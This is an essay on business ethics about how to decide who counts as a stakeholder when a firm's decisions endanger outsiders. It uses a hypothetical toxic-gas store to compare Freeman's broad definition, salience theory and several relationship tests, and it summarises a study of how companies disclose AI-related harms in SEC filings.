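# Who counts as a stakeholder when a firm's decisions put outsiders at risk

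## Stakeholders, shareholders and people put at risk

In business ethics, a firm's stakeholders are the people and groups whose interests its managers must take into account for those people's own sake, and not only because neglecting them would cost the firm money. Shareholders, employees, customers and suppliers appear on nearly every list. Disagreement starts with outsiders, people who have no contract, investment, job or other dealings with the firm but whom its decisions can still hurt. For example, a family living downwind of a chemical plant may never have bought anything the plant makes, but a leak could still kill them. Whether the family is a stakeholder depends on what separates a firm's stakeholders from everyone else. This is called the boundary question, and it has no agreed answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* entry points out that much depends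 on where the line falls, yet stakeholder theorists have not given a clear reason for drawing it in one place rather than another.

### Where the word comes from

Freeman and Reed (1983), in *Stockholders and Stakeholders*, found "stakeholder" in Webster's dictionary only in its older gambling sense, the person who holds the bets. The business sense began at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a Californian research organisation whose planning service sold reports to large companies. Slinger (1998), in *Spanning the Gap*, credits the first use to Marion Doscher, a staff writer there. The word was first written down in this sense in 1963, in a document that Freeman (1984), in *Strategic Management*, calls an internal memorandum and Slinger describes as a report for business subscribers. Puyt, Lie and Madsen (2024), in *From SOFT approach to SWOT analysis, a historical reconstruction*, looked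 for the planning service's reports and found that even the copies sent to the Library of Congress were missing. Few people can now check the 1963 wording, and most readers know it through Freeman.

SRI defined stakeholders as "those groups without whose support the organization would cease to exist", and listed shareowners, employees, customers, suppliers, lenders and society. The SRI researchers argued that executives had to understand what these groups wanted in order to set objectives that would win the support the firm needed to survive. Freeman thought survival was the whole point of the definition, and he questioned whether a firm with no debts needs lenders, or whether a privately owned specialty steel firm needs "society". The second doubt matters for the family downwind, because "society" is the only entry that could cover them. The plant may need them not to campaign against its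 permit, but it could carry on if they moved away.

Freeman and Reed found the SRI definition too exclusive for planning, because a protest group can wreck a firm's plans even if the firm doesn't depend on it. They kept a narrow sense of "stakeholder" for groups an organisation depends on for its continued survival, and added a wide sense that included hostile groups as well as friendly ones. Freeman's book, published a year later, built on the wide sense and defined a stakeholder as any person or group who "can affect or is affected by the achievement of the organization's objectives". Most later writers start from this broad definition or argue with it.

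The 1963 definition is based on what the firm needs from people. The 1984 definition covers everyone with power over the firm and people the firm has power over. On its face, the second group includes the downwind family.

Freeman took it as obvious that managers must reckon with groups that can affect the firm. He argued for including groups that the firm merely affects because they might later retaliate. Groups with no influence twenty years earlier had since acquired some, largely because firms had ignored how their actions affected these groups. Freeman (2004), in *The Stakeholder Approach Revisited*, is more open about this reasoning. He and a colleague had worked out the definition in 1977 and 1978 for a management course at the Bell System, the American telephone company, and they had taken the viewpoint of senior management. They held that managers should worry about a group if it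 could affect the firm, or if the firm could affect it and it could "reciprocate". A family killed by a leak will not reciprocate, and neither will people who fall ill decades later and never learn which firm exposed them. The broad definition covers these people, but the strategic reasoning behind it mostly does not apply to them.

A smaller fault in the wording is that a strict reader could leave out accident victims, because a leak is not the achievement of anybody's objectives. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Stakeholder* entry avoids this problem by referring to the "operations of a business" instead, which is the sensible way to read the broad definition when the subject is risk.

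### Whom the firm is for

On the shareholder model, managers should run the firm for its shareholders, within limits set by law and ethics. In practice this usually means making them as much money as possible. Al Dunlap, then chief executive of Scott Paper, put the view crudely in a passage that Slinger quotes: "Stakeholders don't pay a penny for their stake. Shareholders do." In the traditional version, Freeman and Reed write, managers look after shareholders' interests as a trustee looks after a beneficiary's. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes the shareholder model as the dominant view in business schools and in business; its defenders appeal to ownership, promises or efficiency. A firm run this way still benefits other people, since staff get wages and customers get goods. The dispute is over what remains after the firm has met its contracts, which on this model should go to building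 shareholders' wealth.

On the stakeholder model, managers should run the firm for several groups, usually shareholders, employees, customers, suppliers and the community. Early versions required managers to "balance" these groups' interests, and critics have asked ever since what balancing involves and whose interests count. Freeman, in his 2004 retrospect, rejects setting shareholders against everyone else, because a firm does well only if the interests of all its stakeholders move in roughly the same direction over time. That is plausible for employees and suppliers, but less plausible for a plant's neighbours when a cheaper valve saves the firm money every year and makes a leak slightly more likely.

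Choosing the stakeholder model does not settle whether those neighbours count. *Stakeholder Theory*, a handbook chapter by Phillips, Barney, Freeman and colleagues, describes business as a set of relationships among groups that have a legitimate interest in the firm and "upon whom the firm depends to achieve its objectives". The chapter includes communities among these groups, but its dependence requirement brings back much of the 1963 definition. A household that the plant does not depend on would seem not to qualify, however legitimate its interest in not being poisoned. The chapter also concedes that no attempt to set the limits of stakeholder theory has won general acceptance.

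### Four terms for harm and who bears it

An externality is a harm or benefit of a firm's activity that falls on others and does not enter the firm's accounts. When a bar plays loud music until two in the morning, the tenants upstairs lose sleep, but the bar's accounts record only the drink sales. Slinger uses nearly the same idea to define stakeholders as the people a company affects outside any contract, where society would in principle prefer that a contract existed.

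Imposing a risk means acting in a way that exposes someone else to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A driver who reads messages while passing a school imposes a risk on the children, even if he hits no one. A risk can go unnoticed for forty years, both by the people who bear it and by the managers who create it, whereas tenants disturbed by a bar notice the disturbance every night.

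In company law, a fiduciary duty is the duty of directors to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. Suppose a director of a bakery chain learns that the company wants to buy a shop, quietly buys it first, and sells it to the company at a profit. She has broken her duty of loyalty and wronged the company, but not the people who live above the shop.

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the firm's remaining debts. Suppose a delivery company has £2 million, including its insurance, and one of its vans causes a crash for which a court awards £5 million. The company pays what it can and closes. Its shares are worthless, but the shareholders keep their houses and savings, and the injured people go without at least £3 million. A bank that lent to the company could have anticipated this risk and charged more interest or asked the owners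 for a personal guarantee, but a pedestrian hit by the van had no chance to bargain.

### Affected, owed something, or a stakeholder

People arguing about who counts as a stakeholder often treat three separate questions as one: whether the firm's decision affects a person, whether that person has a moral claim on the firm, and whether that person has the particular claim of a stakeholder.

People can suffer from a firm's success without having any complaint against it. When the bakery chain starts selling better bread, the baker across the road loses customers and perhaps her business. Freeman and Reed include competitors among stakeholders in their wide sense of the term. Slinger words his definition to exclude competitors who lose through fair competition. He seems right on the moral question, because the chain has not wronged the rival baker even though she is worse off.

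A pedestrian plainly has a moral claim on a delivery company, which must not send out a van with bad brakes. We can know this without deciding whom the company is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the shareholder and stakeholder models are views about the ends of running a firm, and neither plausibly permits a firm to pursue those ends by any means it likes.

A stakeholder's claim goes further because it concerns what the firm should aim to do. If employees are stakeholders, managers considering closing a site must treat the lost jobs as a reason against closing it, even if closure would break no contract and violate nobody's rights. The pedestrian can demand sound brakes, but she cannot demand that the company consider her convenience when it decides where to put its depots, unless she has some further connection to the company.

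In 1984, Freeman distinguished two senses in which managers can call a group "legitimate." In the first, managers are justified in spending time and money on the group because it has the power to change the firm's course, whether or not its demands are appropriate. In the second, the group has a rightful claim on the firm's resources. Freeman set the second sense aside and built his book on the first, which would cover even an extortionist. Meeting his broad definition of a stakeholder therefore doesn't by itself mean that the firm owes a group anything.

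A firm affects its employees, it owes them decent treatment, and every version of the stakeholder model includes them, so it seldom matters much if someone confuses these three points. The distinctions matter more for the family downwind. Even whether the firm affects them is not a simple question, because the plant may run for its whole life without a leak, exposing them to danger but never physically harming them. Their moral claim still seems strong, because a firm should not risk strangers' lives to save a little on maintenance. Whether they also have a stakeholder's claim is open, because the danger may be their only connection to the plant.

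A board that confuses the questions can make either of two mistakes. It may decide that the family are not stakeholders and conclude that it owes them nothing, which does not follow, as the pedestrian's case shows. Or it may give them the same standing as its staff simply because the plant affects them. It would then have to do the same for everyone its decisions affect, including rival chemical firms.

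That second mistake could even leave the family less safe. If the family is one group among several whose interests the managers balance, a large enough gain to the others might outweigh the danger to the family. A constraint would protect them better, because it limits what the firm may do to people and the firm's gains do not ordinarily outweigh it. They might be entitled to that protection without being stakeholders. Stakeholder status would give the managers a reason to look after the family's interests even where no constraint applies, for instance when the firm chooses between two sites that are both acceptably safe.

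Someone deciding for the plant, or judging the people who did, faces these judgements in roughly this order:

1. Whom could the decision harm, including people with no dealings with the firm?
2. Which of them are stakeholders, and can exposure to risk alone make someone one?
3. What does the firm owe to those who are not?
4. How should a small chance of great harm weigh against the firm's gains?
5. What does the law let directors consider, and what does it make them consider?
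6. Who speaks for the people at risk?

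## Listing everyone the decision could harm

A board does better to work out whom a decision could hurt before asking whether those people count as stakeholders. If it starts from its existing list of stakeholders, it will consider only the risks to people it already deals with.

Suppose a chemical firm with assets of $400 million plans to build a toxic-gas store beside a town of 20,000 people. The chance of a major release is 1 in 10,000 each year, and a release would kill about 2,000 people. The board must choose between this design and another that would remove the risk at a cost of $1 million a year.

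### Tracing each route to the people at its end

To list everyone at risk, the board can trace each way harm could spread from the store. For the gas itself, it asks what could let the gas escape, which way the wind blows, how far the cloud would stay deadly, and who is within that distance by day and by night. Tankers bring the gas by road, so people along their routes could also be harmed. Water from firefighters' hoses could wash chemicals into a river, which would carry them to people who draw water downstream. A release could also bankrupt the firm, leaving its workers and creditors unpaid.

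Each route ends at a place and a time, and it helps to describe the people there by their position on the route. "Anyone asleep within two miles downwind" takes in lodgers, hospital patients and a lorry driver parked for the night. "The local community" may bring to mind only the householders who come to public meetings. For the gas store, the list would include at least these people and organisations:

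- The workers would breathe the gas first. If a release closed the firm, the survivors would also lose their jobs.
- The lender is in no physical danger, but it could lose its money if the victims' claims bankrupted the firm.
- The townspeople would suffer most of the deaths, and many of them have never had any dealings with the firm.
- A village across the border lies downwind on some days. Its people have no vote in the country that issues the permit.
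- Children not yet born will grow up beside the store. If it runs for forty years, the chance of at least one major release in that time is about 1 in 250, and a release late in that period would kill people who did not exist when the board decided.
- A rival firm could lose customers if the store lets the firm sell more cheaply.

The firm should also list the people the safer design could harm. That design releases no gas, but someone bears its cost of $1 million a year, perhaps shareholders through lower profits or customers through higher prices.

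At this stage, the board does not remove anyone from the list for living far away or facing only a small chance of harm. It also keeps the rival on the list. The rival's complaint may be as weak as that of the baker who lost customers to better bread, but deciding that requires a moral judgement, and so far the board has only been collecting facts. The rival's staff may also live in the town, where the gas threatens them as much as anyone else.

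### Whom managers notice

Managers have limited time, and some people are harder to ignore than others. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) is about who gets managers' attention. It defines "salience" as the priority managers give to competing claims and traces it to three attributes.

A person or group has power if it can get the firm to do something it would not otherwise do. Power can rest on force, on money and goods, or on symbols such as public esteem. Legitimacy is a general perception that what someone does is proper by the norms of their society. A claim is urgent if the people making it find delay unacceptable and the matter is very important to them. All three can be gained or lost, and they depend partly on how people see the situation.

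Combining the attributes gives seven classes. Mitchell and colleagues predict that a person's salience will be low if managers perceive one attribute in them, moderate if they perceive two and high if they perceive all three. They treat someone with none of the three as a non-stakeholder or, at most, a potential stakeholder.

| Class | Attributes | Example from Mitchell and colleagues | Example at the gas store |
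|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | Dismissed employees who could sue | A television station that has never looked into the store |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | Charities that receive company donations | Townspeople who do not know about the danger |
| Demanding | Urgency | A lone picketer who blames a chemical company for the end of the world | The rival, if it begs the firm not to build |
| Dominant | Power and legitimacy | Owners and major creditors | The lender |
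| Dependent | Legitimacy and urgency | Residents after the Exxon Valdez oil spill | Townspeople after a release |
| Dangerous | Power and urgency | Saboteurs | Someone threatening to blow open the tanks |
| Definitive | All three | IBM shareholders who turned on its managers in 1993 | The lender, once the firm misses a payment |

Before a release, the townspeople are in the same class as a soup kitchen that receives the firm's donations. Mitchell and colleagues write that there is "absolutely no pressure on managers" to deal actively with stakeholders in this class, although managers may choose to.

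One could place the town higher. Mitchell and colleagues allow that people can have an attribute without being aware of it, as with the neighbours of a nuclear plant that is about to melt down. Those neighbours have a serious claim but may not act on it because they don't know how little time they have. The gas store is a harder case because it is not about to fail. The danger is the same from day to day, so it might not seem to need attention until the day of the release.

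In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil into Prince William Sound, in Alaska. Mitchell and colleagues say that several groups then had urgent and legitimate claims but little or no power to make Exxon meet them. These "dependent" stakeholders, who included local residents, sea mammals, birds and even the natural environment, had to rely on the company's goodwill or on somebody stronger. The Alaska state government and the courts took up their claims, and with a powerful ally the residents moved into the definitive class. But this help came after the spill. Late help can still do a lot for a fisherman who has lost a season's catch, but it can't help the 2,000 people whom a gas release would kill, though their families might get compensation.

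Salience is about whom managers notice, which differs from who ought to count. Mitchell and colleagues make this distinction when they say that identifying stakeholders calls for a normative theory of how managers should act, while salience calls for a descriptive theory of how managers do act. They also say that they are not arguing for attention to one class over another. But they don't always keep the two questions apart. Elsewhere they use the three attributes to identify the people to whom managers should pay attention, and they close by offering the theory as a way to understand which stakeholders "do really count".

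They have a reasonable argument for including power. A hostile group can disrupt a firm so badly that it can no longer meet anyone's legitimate claims, so managers who want to honour those claims must watch the hostile group too. This is a good reason for a board to know who is powerful, but not to leave the powerless off its list. A manager who used the table above to decide who deserves attention would more or less leave them off.

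How far power sways managers also depends on the firm's culture. Jones, Felps and Bigley (2007) describe five "stakeholder cultures", which range from amoral cultures built on individual self-interest, through cultures of limited morality that serve shareholders, to cultures with a broad moral concern for others. The same town could therefore get much attention from one board and almost none from another, even though the gas was equally dangerous.

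### People whom the firm affects and who cannot affect it

In *Regarding Marginal Stakeholders*, Gibson (2017) argues for giving specific regard to marginal stakeholders, the people whom a firm affects but who have "no actual or foreseeable influence" over its strategic goals. Gibson reports that several leading stakeholder theorists deny that these people are legitimate stakeholders. Other theorists think that advocates with more leverage, or human rights, will protect them anyway.

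The Alaskan residents did find such advocates. Their state had its own government and working courts, and Exxon could not easily ignore either. The village across the border from the gas store may not have that help. Its government might not want to quarrel with a richer neighbour, and the courts where the firm does business might refuse to hear the villagers. Gibson is concerned with situations like this, where a firm has benefited, identifiable people have suffered for it, and they live where the authorities ignore rights or the law offers no real remedy. Gibson concludes that a corporation must consider its duties to everyone it affects, including the powerless.

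A dispute over mercury poisoning in Kodaikanal, in southern India, shows how much influence can matter even when a claim stays the same. *A Story of Marginalisation* (Bondy and Charles, 2020) reports that the consumer-goods company Unilever routinely ignored attempts to discuss financial compensation. On 30 July 2015 the musician Sofia Ashraf posted a rap video about the poisoning. By 4 August the video had more than a million views and Unilever's account had posted the first of four tweets about the poisoning. The chief executive tweeted about it the next day. In March 2016 the company agreed to make payments to 591 former workers, members of their association and families, "on humanitarian considerations".

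The settlement came eight months after the video, so other pressures may have contributed. But the speed of the first public response suggests that the workers' new audience mattered, because nobody's exposure to mercury had changed that week. As former employees, the workers also had a closer tie to the company than the gas store's neighbours have to the chemical firm.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Marginalized Stakeholder Theory*, gives a South African example of people organising power for themselves. The Treatment Action Campaign, a group of people with HIV/AIDS and other local activists, challenged 39 multinational drug companies over the price of patented medicines. The companies changed their prices only when they stood to lose substantial profit. Chowdhury argues that thinking in terms of salience rewards powerful stakeholders at the expense of marginalised ones. Derry (2012), in *Reclaiming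 Marginalized Stakeholders*, argues that scholars should give up the search for "who and what really counts" because it takes the manager's viewpoint for granted.

Derry's proposal goes too far for a board, which cannot decide what to do without deciding who counts. But her objection is fair when applied to the first list. If the managers at the gas firm write the list from memory, they will include the people who phone them, sue them or lend them money. They are less likely to think of the village, and the unborn children cannot campaign before the board decides. Tracing the routes avoids this problem, because a gas cloud reaches people whether or not the managers have heard of them.

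### What the broad definition lets in

Freeman's broad definition, which covers anyone who can affect the firm or whom the firm affects, works well as a check against omissions. It includes the workers and the lender, and also the town and the village if it covers accidents. Including the unborn children requires slightly wider wording, because the firm does not affect them yet. Mark Starik's 1994 definition does this by including those who "are or might be influenced by" an organisation.

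The trouble with the definition is that, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, it leaves the field open to "virtually anyone". A rival qualifies twice, because it can lose customers to the firm and take customers from it. A saboteur qualifies because he can affect the firm. Mitchell and colleagues are uneasy about this, and say that managers should "identify" dangerous stakeholders without "acknowledging" them.

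It is simpler to list the saboteur among the possible causes of a release, along with a corroded valve. The board needs to know about him so that it can protect the town, but it need not list him as a potential victim. Freeman's definition covers both anyone who "can affect" a firm and anyone who "is affected by" it. These are separate questions, and a board that lists both groups together will find it hard to see who is in danger.

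The second half of the definition is broad even by itself. In *Animals as Stakeholders*, Smart argues that animals should count as stakeholders of the businesses they are involved in, because they affect those businesses' objectives and are affected by the pursuit of them, though their interests need not weigh as much as human interests. If a firm's products reach much of the public, the definition may exclude nobody. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) ask whether everyone is a stakeholder now that AI systems are public-facing.

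Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 people they call secondary stakeholders, including activists and people whose data goes into AI systems. They define the group as those who influence AI systems broadly but have no direct contract with one. Their examples include the Hollywood writers who went on strike over threats to their jobs and the Reddit moderators who closed more than 8,000 forums to protest the company's data deals. This definition covers many people besides customers, but it still requires influence. It would exclude a person whom an AI system harms but who has contributed nothing to it and cannot disrupt it, even though the study is about people on the margins.

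Some narrower definitions would shorten the gas-store list in very different ways. Mitchell and colleagues collected more than two dozen definitions published between 1963 and 1995. Cornell and Shapiro, in 1987, had in mind claimants with contracts, which would keep only the workers and the lender. Savage and three colleagues, in 1991, required both an interest in the organisation's actions and the ability to influence it. The lender meets both conditions, as does the town if it can block the permit, but the village probably does not. Langtry, in 1994, counted people for whose well-being the firm is significantly responsible, as well as those with a moral or legal claim on it. This plausibly covers the town, the village and the children.

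The disagreement has grown since then. A set of 2,728 management articles published up to 2012 contains 593 different definitions of a stakeholder. Philosophers call a concept "essentially contested" when people go on disputing its proper use without any prospect of a final definition. If "stakeholder" is such a concept, better wording will not settle the matter, and the useful debate is about why the boundary should be drawn in a particular place.

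A board cannot wait for the debate over who counts as a stakeholder to end before it lists the people its decision could harm. A definition that is too broad does little harm at this stage, because the board can remove names later and explain why. If the definition is too narrow, the board may never learn that there is a village downwind.

### Risks to the firm in place of risks to people

A list can also go wrong if it includes only dangers to the company. The gas firm's managers might write down lawsuits, fines, a lost permit and damage to the firm's reputation. That list would include the townspeople only as possible litigants and would hardly include the children not yet born. It would still look thorough, because a release that killed 2,000 people would probably bring everything on it.

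Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, must disclose "material" risks, which are those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a security. Defenders of this standard, called financial materiality, expect harm to other people to eventually cost the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue, so a list written for investors will end up including it. Under the rival standard, impact materiality, a company should also disclose the risks that its activities create for people, even if those risks never cost the company anything. Requiring both is known as double materiality.

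Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested the defenders' expectation on AI. They used three public databases to collect 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026 in which an AI system had contributed to harm. They also gathered 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system involved in at least one of these incidents. Two language models sorted the incidents and the risk warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and human coders who checked samples agreed closely with the main model.

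For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company's filings already disclosed that type of risk when the incident began, and whether its next regular filing did. They also counted an incident as disclosed afterwards if the company reported it in one of the shorter filings made between regular ones. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned of that type of harm in its filings both before and after the incident. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of harm in its filings before or after.

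In 950 of the 1,901 incidents that could be compared, about half, the company did not disclose the type of risk either before or after the incident. Companies disclosed the risk type in their filings for 67% of system failures (security flaws, false output and systems that break down in use), but for only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation, surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable news and the concentration of power. They never disclosed the risk type for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole.

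Disclosure has improved considerably for most kinds of harm, but barely for social system harms. The share of all incidents whose risk type companies had not disclosed in advance fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, that share was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since. Differences between companies do not explain the gap. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures but for none of its social system harms.

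Even when a filing discloses a risk, it may leave out the victims. Among incidents involving AI safety and system failures, Allmendinger and colleagues found 383 with a disclosed risk type. For 245 of these, the relevant passages described harm only to the company. Similarly, 42% of online fraud incidents were of a type that the company never disclosed, though fraud sounds like an obvious business risk. In most of them, a user or third party had misused the system, for instance to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, and the victims bore the loss.

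Matching by type of risk favors the companies. For example, Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure when its Bing chatbot later made things up. Two language models checked 94 of the matches, and each classified 89 of the filings as describing the harm that occurred. But nearly half did so only in general terms, so a stricter test would find less disclosure.

A looser test, which merges the 24 types into seven broad domains, finds more disclosure. Under this test, 42% of all incidents remain undisclosed, but the figure for social system harms drops from 98% to 58%. The gap between the two groups of harms narrows but does not close. The 2% coverage of social system harms therefore depends on treating damage to the news supply, for example, as a different kind of risk from a chatbot's mistakes. That distinction seems right, since nobody would learn from a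 warning about wrong answers that a search engine might bankrupt newspapers.

The data have other limits. The databases rely on press reports, which favour large English-speaking companies. The sample excludes incidents involving firms that file nothing with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which has more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so they could not tell whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing or had a cost it did not report. They do not treat the omissions as breaches of the law. SEC filings exist to inform investors, and a company could in principle keep a much better internal list of the people it endangers.

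Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could get more of these harms into the filings by making companies pay for them, for instance through fines. That would help where the company can afford to pay. The gas firm has $400 million, and once fines and the victims' claims used up that money, further deaths would add nothing to its losses. An investor could then read the same warning of financial ruin whether a release would kill 2,000 people or 4,000.

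## Testing whether a tie to the firm is strong enough

After listing the people at risk, the board still has to decide which of them are stakeholders. Most proposals narrower than Freeman's are relationship tests, under which only people with a specified tie to the firm count, such as a contract, an investment or a part in joint work.

Attas (2004), in *A Moral Stakeholder Theory of the Firm*, gives a general argument for requiring some such tie. He thinks a stakeholder theory must meet five conditions to differ from the shareholder model. It must give moral reasons for looking after stakeholders, not just treat them as a means to higher profits. It must pick out a limited group. It must do so on morally relevant grounds, which rules out power as a ground. The claims it gives stakeholders must go beyond those people have simply as persons. Those claims must also hold against the firm in particular,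 not against everyone.

The last two conditions make it hard to count the people near the gas store as stakeholders. They have a right not to be poisoned, but they hold it against every farmer, driver and factory in the country, and everyone else on earth has the same right, so it can't be what makes them stakeholders in this firm. If they are stakeholders, something more specific must connect them to the firm, and the tests differ on what that could be.

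### Having something to lose

Max Clarkson, a business scholar at the University of Toronto, proposed in 1994 that stakeholders are people who bear a risk because of the firm. Voluntary stakeholders bear it because they have put something of value into the firm, such as money or years of work, and involuntary stakeholders because the firm's activities put them in danger. Clarkson's argument rests partly on the meaning of "stake", since someone with nothing at risk doesn't have one. The idea also has moral appeal, because people who could lose from a decision have a reason to want a say in it.

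At the gas store, the workers and the lender are voluntary stakeholders, while the townspeople and the villagers are involuntary ones. The border between the townspeople and the villagers doesn't affect their status. The unborn children also qualify if the test covers risks to people who do not exist yet.

The Clarkson Centre's *Principles of Stakeholder Management* (1999) calls on managers to work with other organisations to minimise harm, and to compensate people for harm that can't be avoided. It also calls on them to avoid altogether any activity that might jeopardise the right to life or whose risks, "if clearly understood, would be patently unacceptable to relevant stakeholders". Many of the townspeople have stayed silent about the gas store because they don't know what it holds. Given the words "if clearly understood", the board cannot treat that silence as acceptance, and has to consider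 what the townspeople would say if they knew that $1 million a year would remove the danger.

Clarkson's test can hardly exclude anyone. The gas firm's activities also put the rival firm at risk, since it could lose customers or even close. Clarkson could make an exception for fair competition, as Slinger does, but that adds a further idea about which risks a firm may impose on others without asking them. Bearing a risk would then be only part of what makes someone a stakeholder.

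Orts and Strudler (2002), in *The Ethical and Environmental Limits of Stakeholder Theory*, take the gambling metaphor more strictly. They cite the business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster's remark that someone with a stake in a game like poker "plays and puts some economic value at risk". The lender has done this, and so have the workers, if we count their labour and careers. The villagers have not joined any game. Orts and Strudler think stakeholder theory works for people who belong to the firm or do business with it, and would not extend it much further. Their test also excludes the townspeople, except those who work for the firm or sell it something.

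Their main argument responds to Mark Starik's proposal to count the natural environment as a stakeholder. Stakeholder theory is useful, they say, because it reminds managers that people besides shareholders have economic interests in a business. But trees, mountains and salt marshes do not experience anything, so they have no interests for a manager to weigh against anyone else's. It is also hard to describe saving a species as serving its interests. An individual animal has needs, but species have come and gone throughout evolution, and it is hard to say that any species needs to continue.

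Orts and Strudler think firms have a duty to respect nature, including a marsh, that goes beyond protecting the clean air and water people depend on. In their view, managers must take this duty into account even though stakeholder theory can't explain it. They also think managers can't fulfill it just by putting a price on the marsh, because some choices shouldn't be based on price at all. They compare this to choosing a spouse for the expected financial advantages.

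The argument shows that something can matter morally to a firm's decisions without being a stakeholder. It gives much weaker support for leaving out people. Orts and Strudler exclude the marsh because it has no interests, but a villager has interests of every kind, including economic ones such as her house and wages. The test leaves her out only because she has never dealt with the firm, and the marsh example doesn't show why that should matter. Orts and Strudler could answer that the theory needs a limit, and that managers can usually tell who does business with them. That is true, but it shows only that this limit is convenient, and another might be almost as convenient.

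Attas instead defines a stakeholder as someone who has much to lose, "financially, socially, or psychologically", if the firm fails. He connects having a stake with commitment as well as risk, and allows that a person may have no choice about it, like someone tied to a wooden stake. Managers cannot see commitment directly, so they look for signs of it, such as long service, refusing other job offers or having nowhere else to go.

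This test splits groups that other tests treat as one. A process worker who has spent twenty years at the plant is a stakeholder, but a contractor hired for a month is not. A shareholder with most of her savings in the firm is a stakeholder, but a day trader is not. Attas does not discuss lenders, but the gas firm's lender would presumably qualify if a default would hurt it badly. The firm owes these people commitment in return, so it should try to keep the relationship going even when it could gain by replacing them.

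The gas could kill the townspeople however well the firm is doing, and they would be safer if the firm closed and emptied its tanks. The town would have much to lose in Attas's sense only if it relied on the plant for jobs, and then its status as a stakeholder would have nothing to do with the danger from the gas. Attas's test is a poor way to find out whom a firm might kill, though it is a good way to decide for whom to run the business, because it picks out the people who share the firm's fortunes.

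### Agreeing to work together

Heugens and van Oosterhout (2002), in *The confines of stakeholder management*, start from the assumption that stakeholder management rests on voluntary action, which they think other writers have not sufficiently acknowledged. They understand a firm's relationship with a stakeholder as something like a contract, a voluntary arrangement between parties who each hope to benefit. It therefore requires parties who are autonomous enough to make an arrangement, whose interests can be aligned, and who can keep their commitments.

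Voluntary arrangements matter because they explain why a firm owes some people more than it owes a stranger. A worker who turns down another job because the gas firm has promised her training has relied on the firm at its request.

The lender meets all three conditions. Most of the workers do too, but a worker with no other employer within reach may not be autonomous enough, because she has to take whatever the firm offers. Attas counts her as a stakeholder for that same reason. One of the sharpest disagreements between the tests is whether being trapped strengthens a person's claim or puts her outside the theory. Attas's answer seems better, since it would be odd if the firm owed her less because she could not leave.

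The townspeople have no arrangement with the firm, and it would struggle to make one. If it offered each of them a yearly payment for accepting the danger, some would refuse, small children could not agree, and those who refused would breathe the same gas as those who accepted. The firm also could not keep a promise of full compensation, so it would itself fail the condition about keeping commitments. If a release killed 2,000 people, the firm's assets of $400 million would come to $200,000 per death, with nothing left for the injured or the lender. The firm would face the same difficulties with the village, which is also across a border, and the unborn children cannot agree to anything.

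The rival could easily meet all three conditions. Two chemical firms might agree to raise their prices together, and both would gain. This would be illegal in most countries because their customers would pay for it. A voluntary arrangement can benefit both parties by harming someone else, and the loan that pays for the gas store may do the same. The firm gets its tanks and the lender gets its interest, while the town bears most of the danger. If managers considered only the people with whom they had such arrangements, they would overlook those whom the arrangements harm or put at risk.

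Heugens and van Oosterhout have an answer, because they say that stakeholder theory is not a comprehensive ethical scheme. A manager who has dealt fairly with every stakeholder may still have other duties. They wanted to know when stakeholder management works, and they support their three conditions with case studies of buyers and suppliers in Dutch manufacturing, where stakeholder management failed when a condition was not met. The studies are useful evidence about bargaining between businesses but much weaker evidence about the town, since every firm in them already had a trading partner. Even if bargaining with the townspeople would fail, the firm may still owe them something, just as a surgeon has to operate carefully on an unconscious patient who can't bargain with her.

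### Giving the firm something it accepts

Phillips (2003), in *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics*, looks for a tie that is weaker than a contract but doesn't include everyone. He complains that if everyone is a stakeholder, "the term is empty and adds no value". He adapts a principle of fair play from the political philosopher John Rawls, under which people who accept the benefits of others' cooperation take on obligations to those who cooperated. Suppose several households dig a well together, and a neighbour who didn't help draws water from it every day. She never promised to help maintain the well, but it seems unfair for her to take the water and leave all the work to them.

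A firm accepts benefits of this kind from its workers, who give it labour, and its lender, who gives it money. Phillips also treats the local community as a legitimate stakeholder. That is plausible for the town if its taxes pay for the roads the tankers use and the fire brigade that would respond to a leak. An advantage of this test over those that require a contract is that it can count the townspeople, who have no contract with the firm.

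Managers can use the principle to work out to whom they have obligations of fairness, but not what those obligations are. Phillips leaves that to the norms of each organisation. He thinks a norm is legitimate if it holds up in discussion among all the parties to it. At the gas store, the townspeople would take part in the discussion about how safe the tanks should be, and the villagers would join them only if they were parties as well.

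It is hard to see how the villagers could be stakeholders on Phillips's account. The firm uses none of their roads and hires none of their people. Phillips argues that the natural environment and social activists are not stakeholders in their own right because the firm has accepted no benefits from them and they have not voluntarily contributed to its work. By the same reasoning, the $1 million a year that the firm saves by leaving the villagers and the townspeople exposed is not a contribution from the villagers, because they did not offer to be exposed and the firm did not ask them.

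That seems backwards, because it gives a stakeholder's claim to someone who does the firm a favour but not to someone the firm endangers. It also suggests that the firm could easily weaken its tie to the town by building a private road, running its own fire brigade and bringing in its workers by bus. The firm would then accept much less from the townspeople, who would be in as much danger as before.

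One of Phillips's two replies is that stakeholder obligations are only part of morality, alongside many other rights and duties. A thief owes his victim money because he stole it, even though the theft did not make them business partners. If the firm wrongs the villagers by endangering them, their complaint might likewise not depend on their being stakeholders, and it would be no weaker for that.

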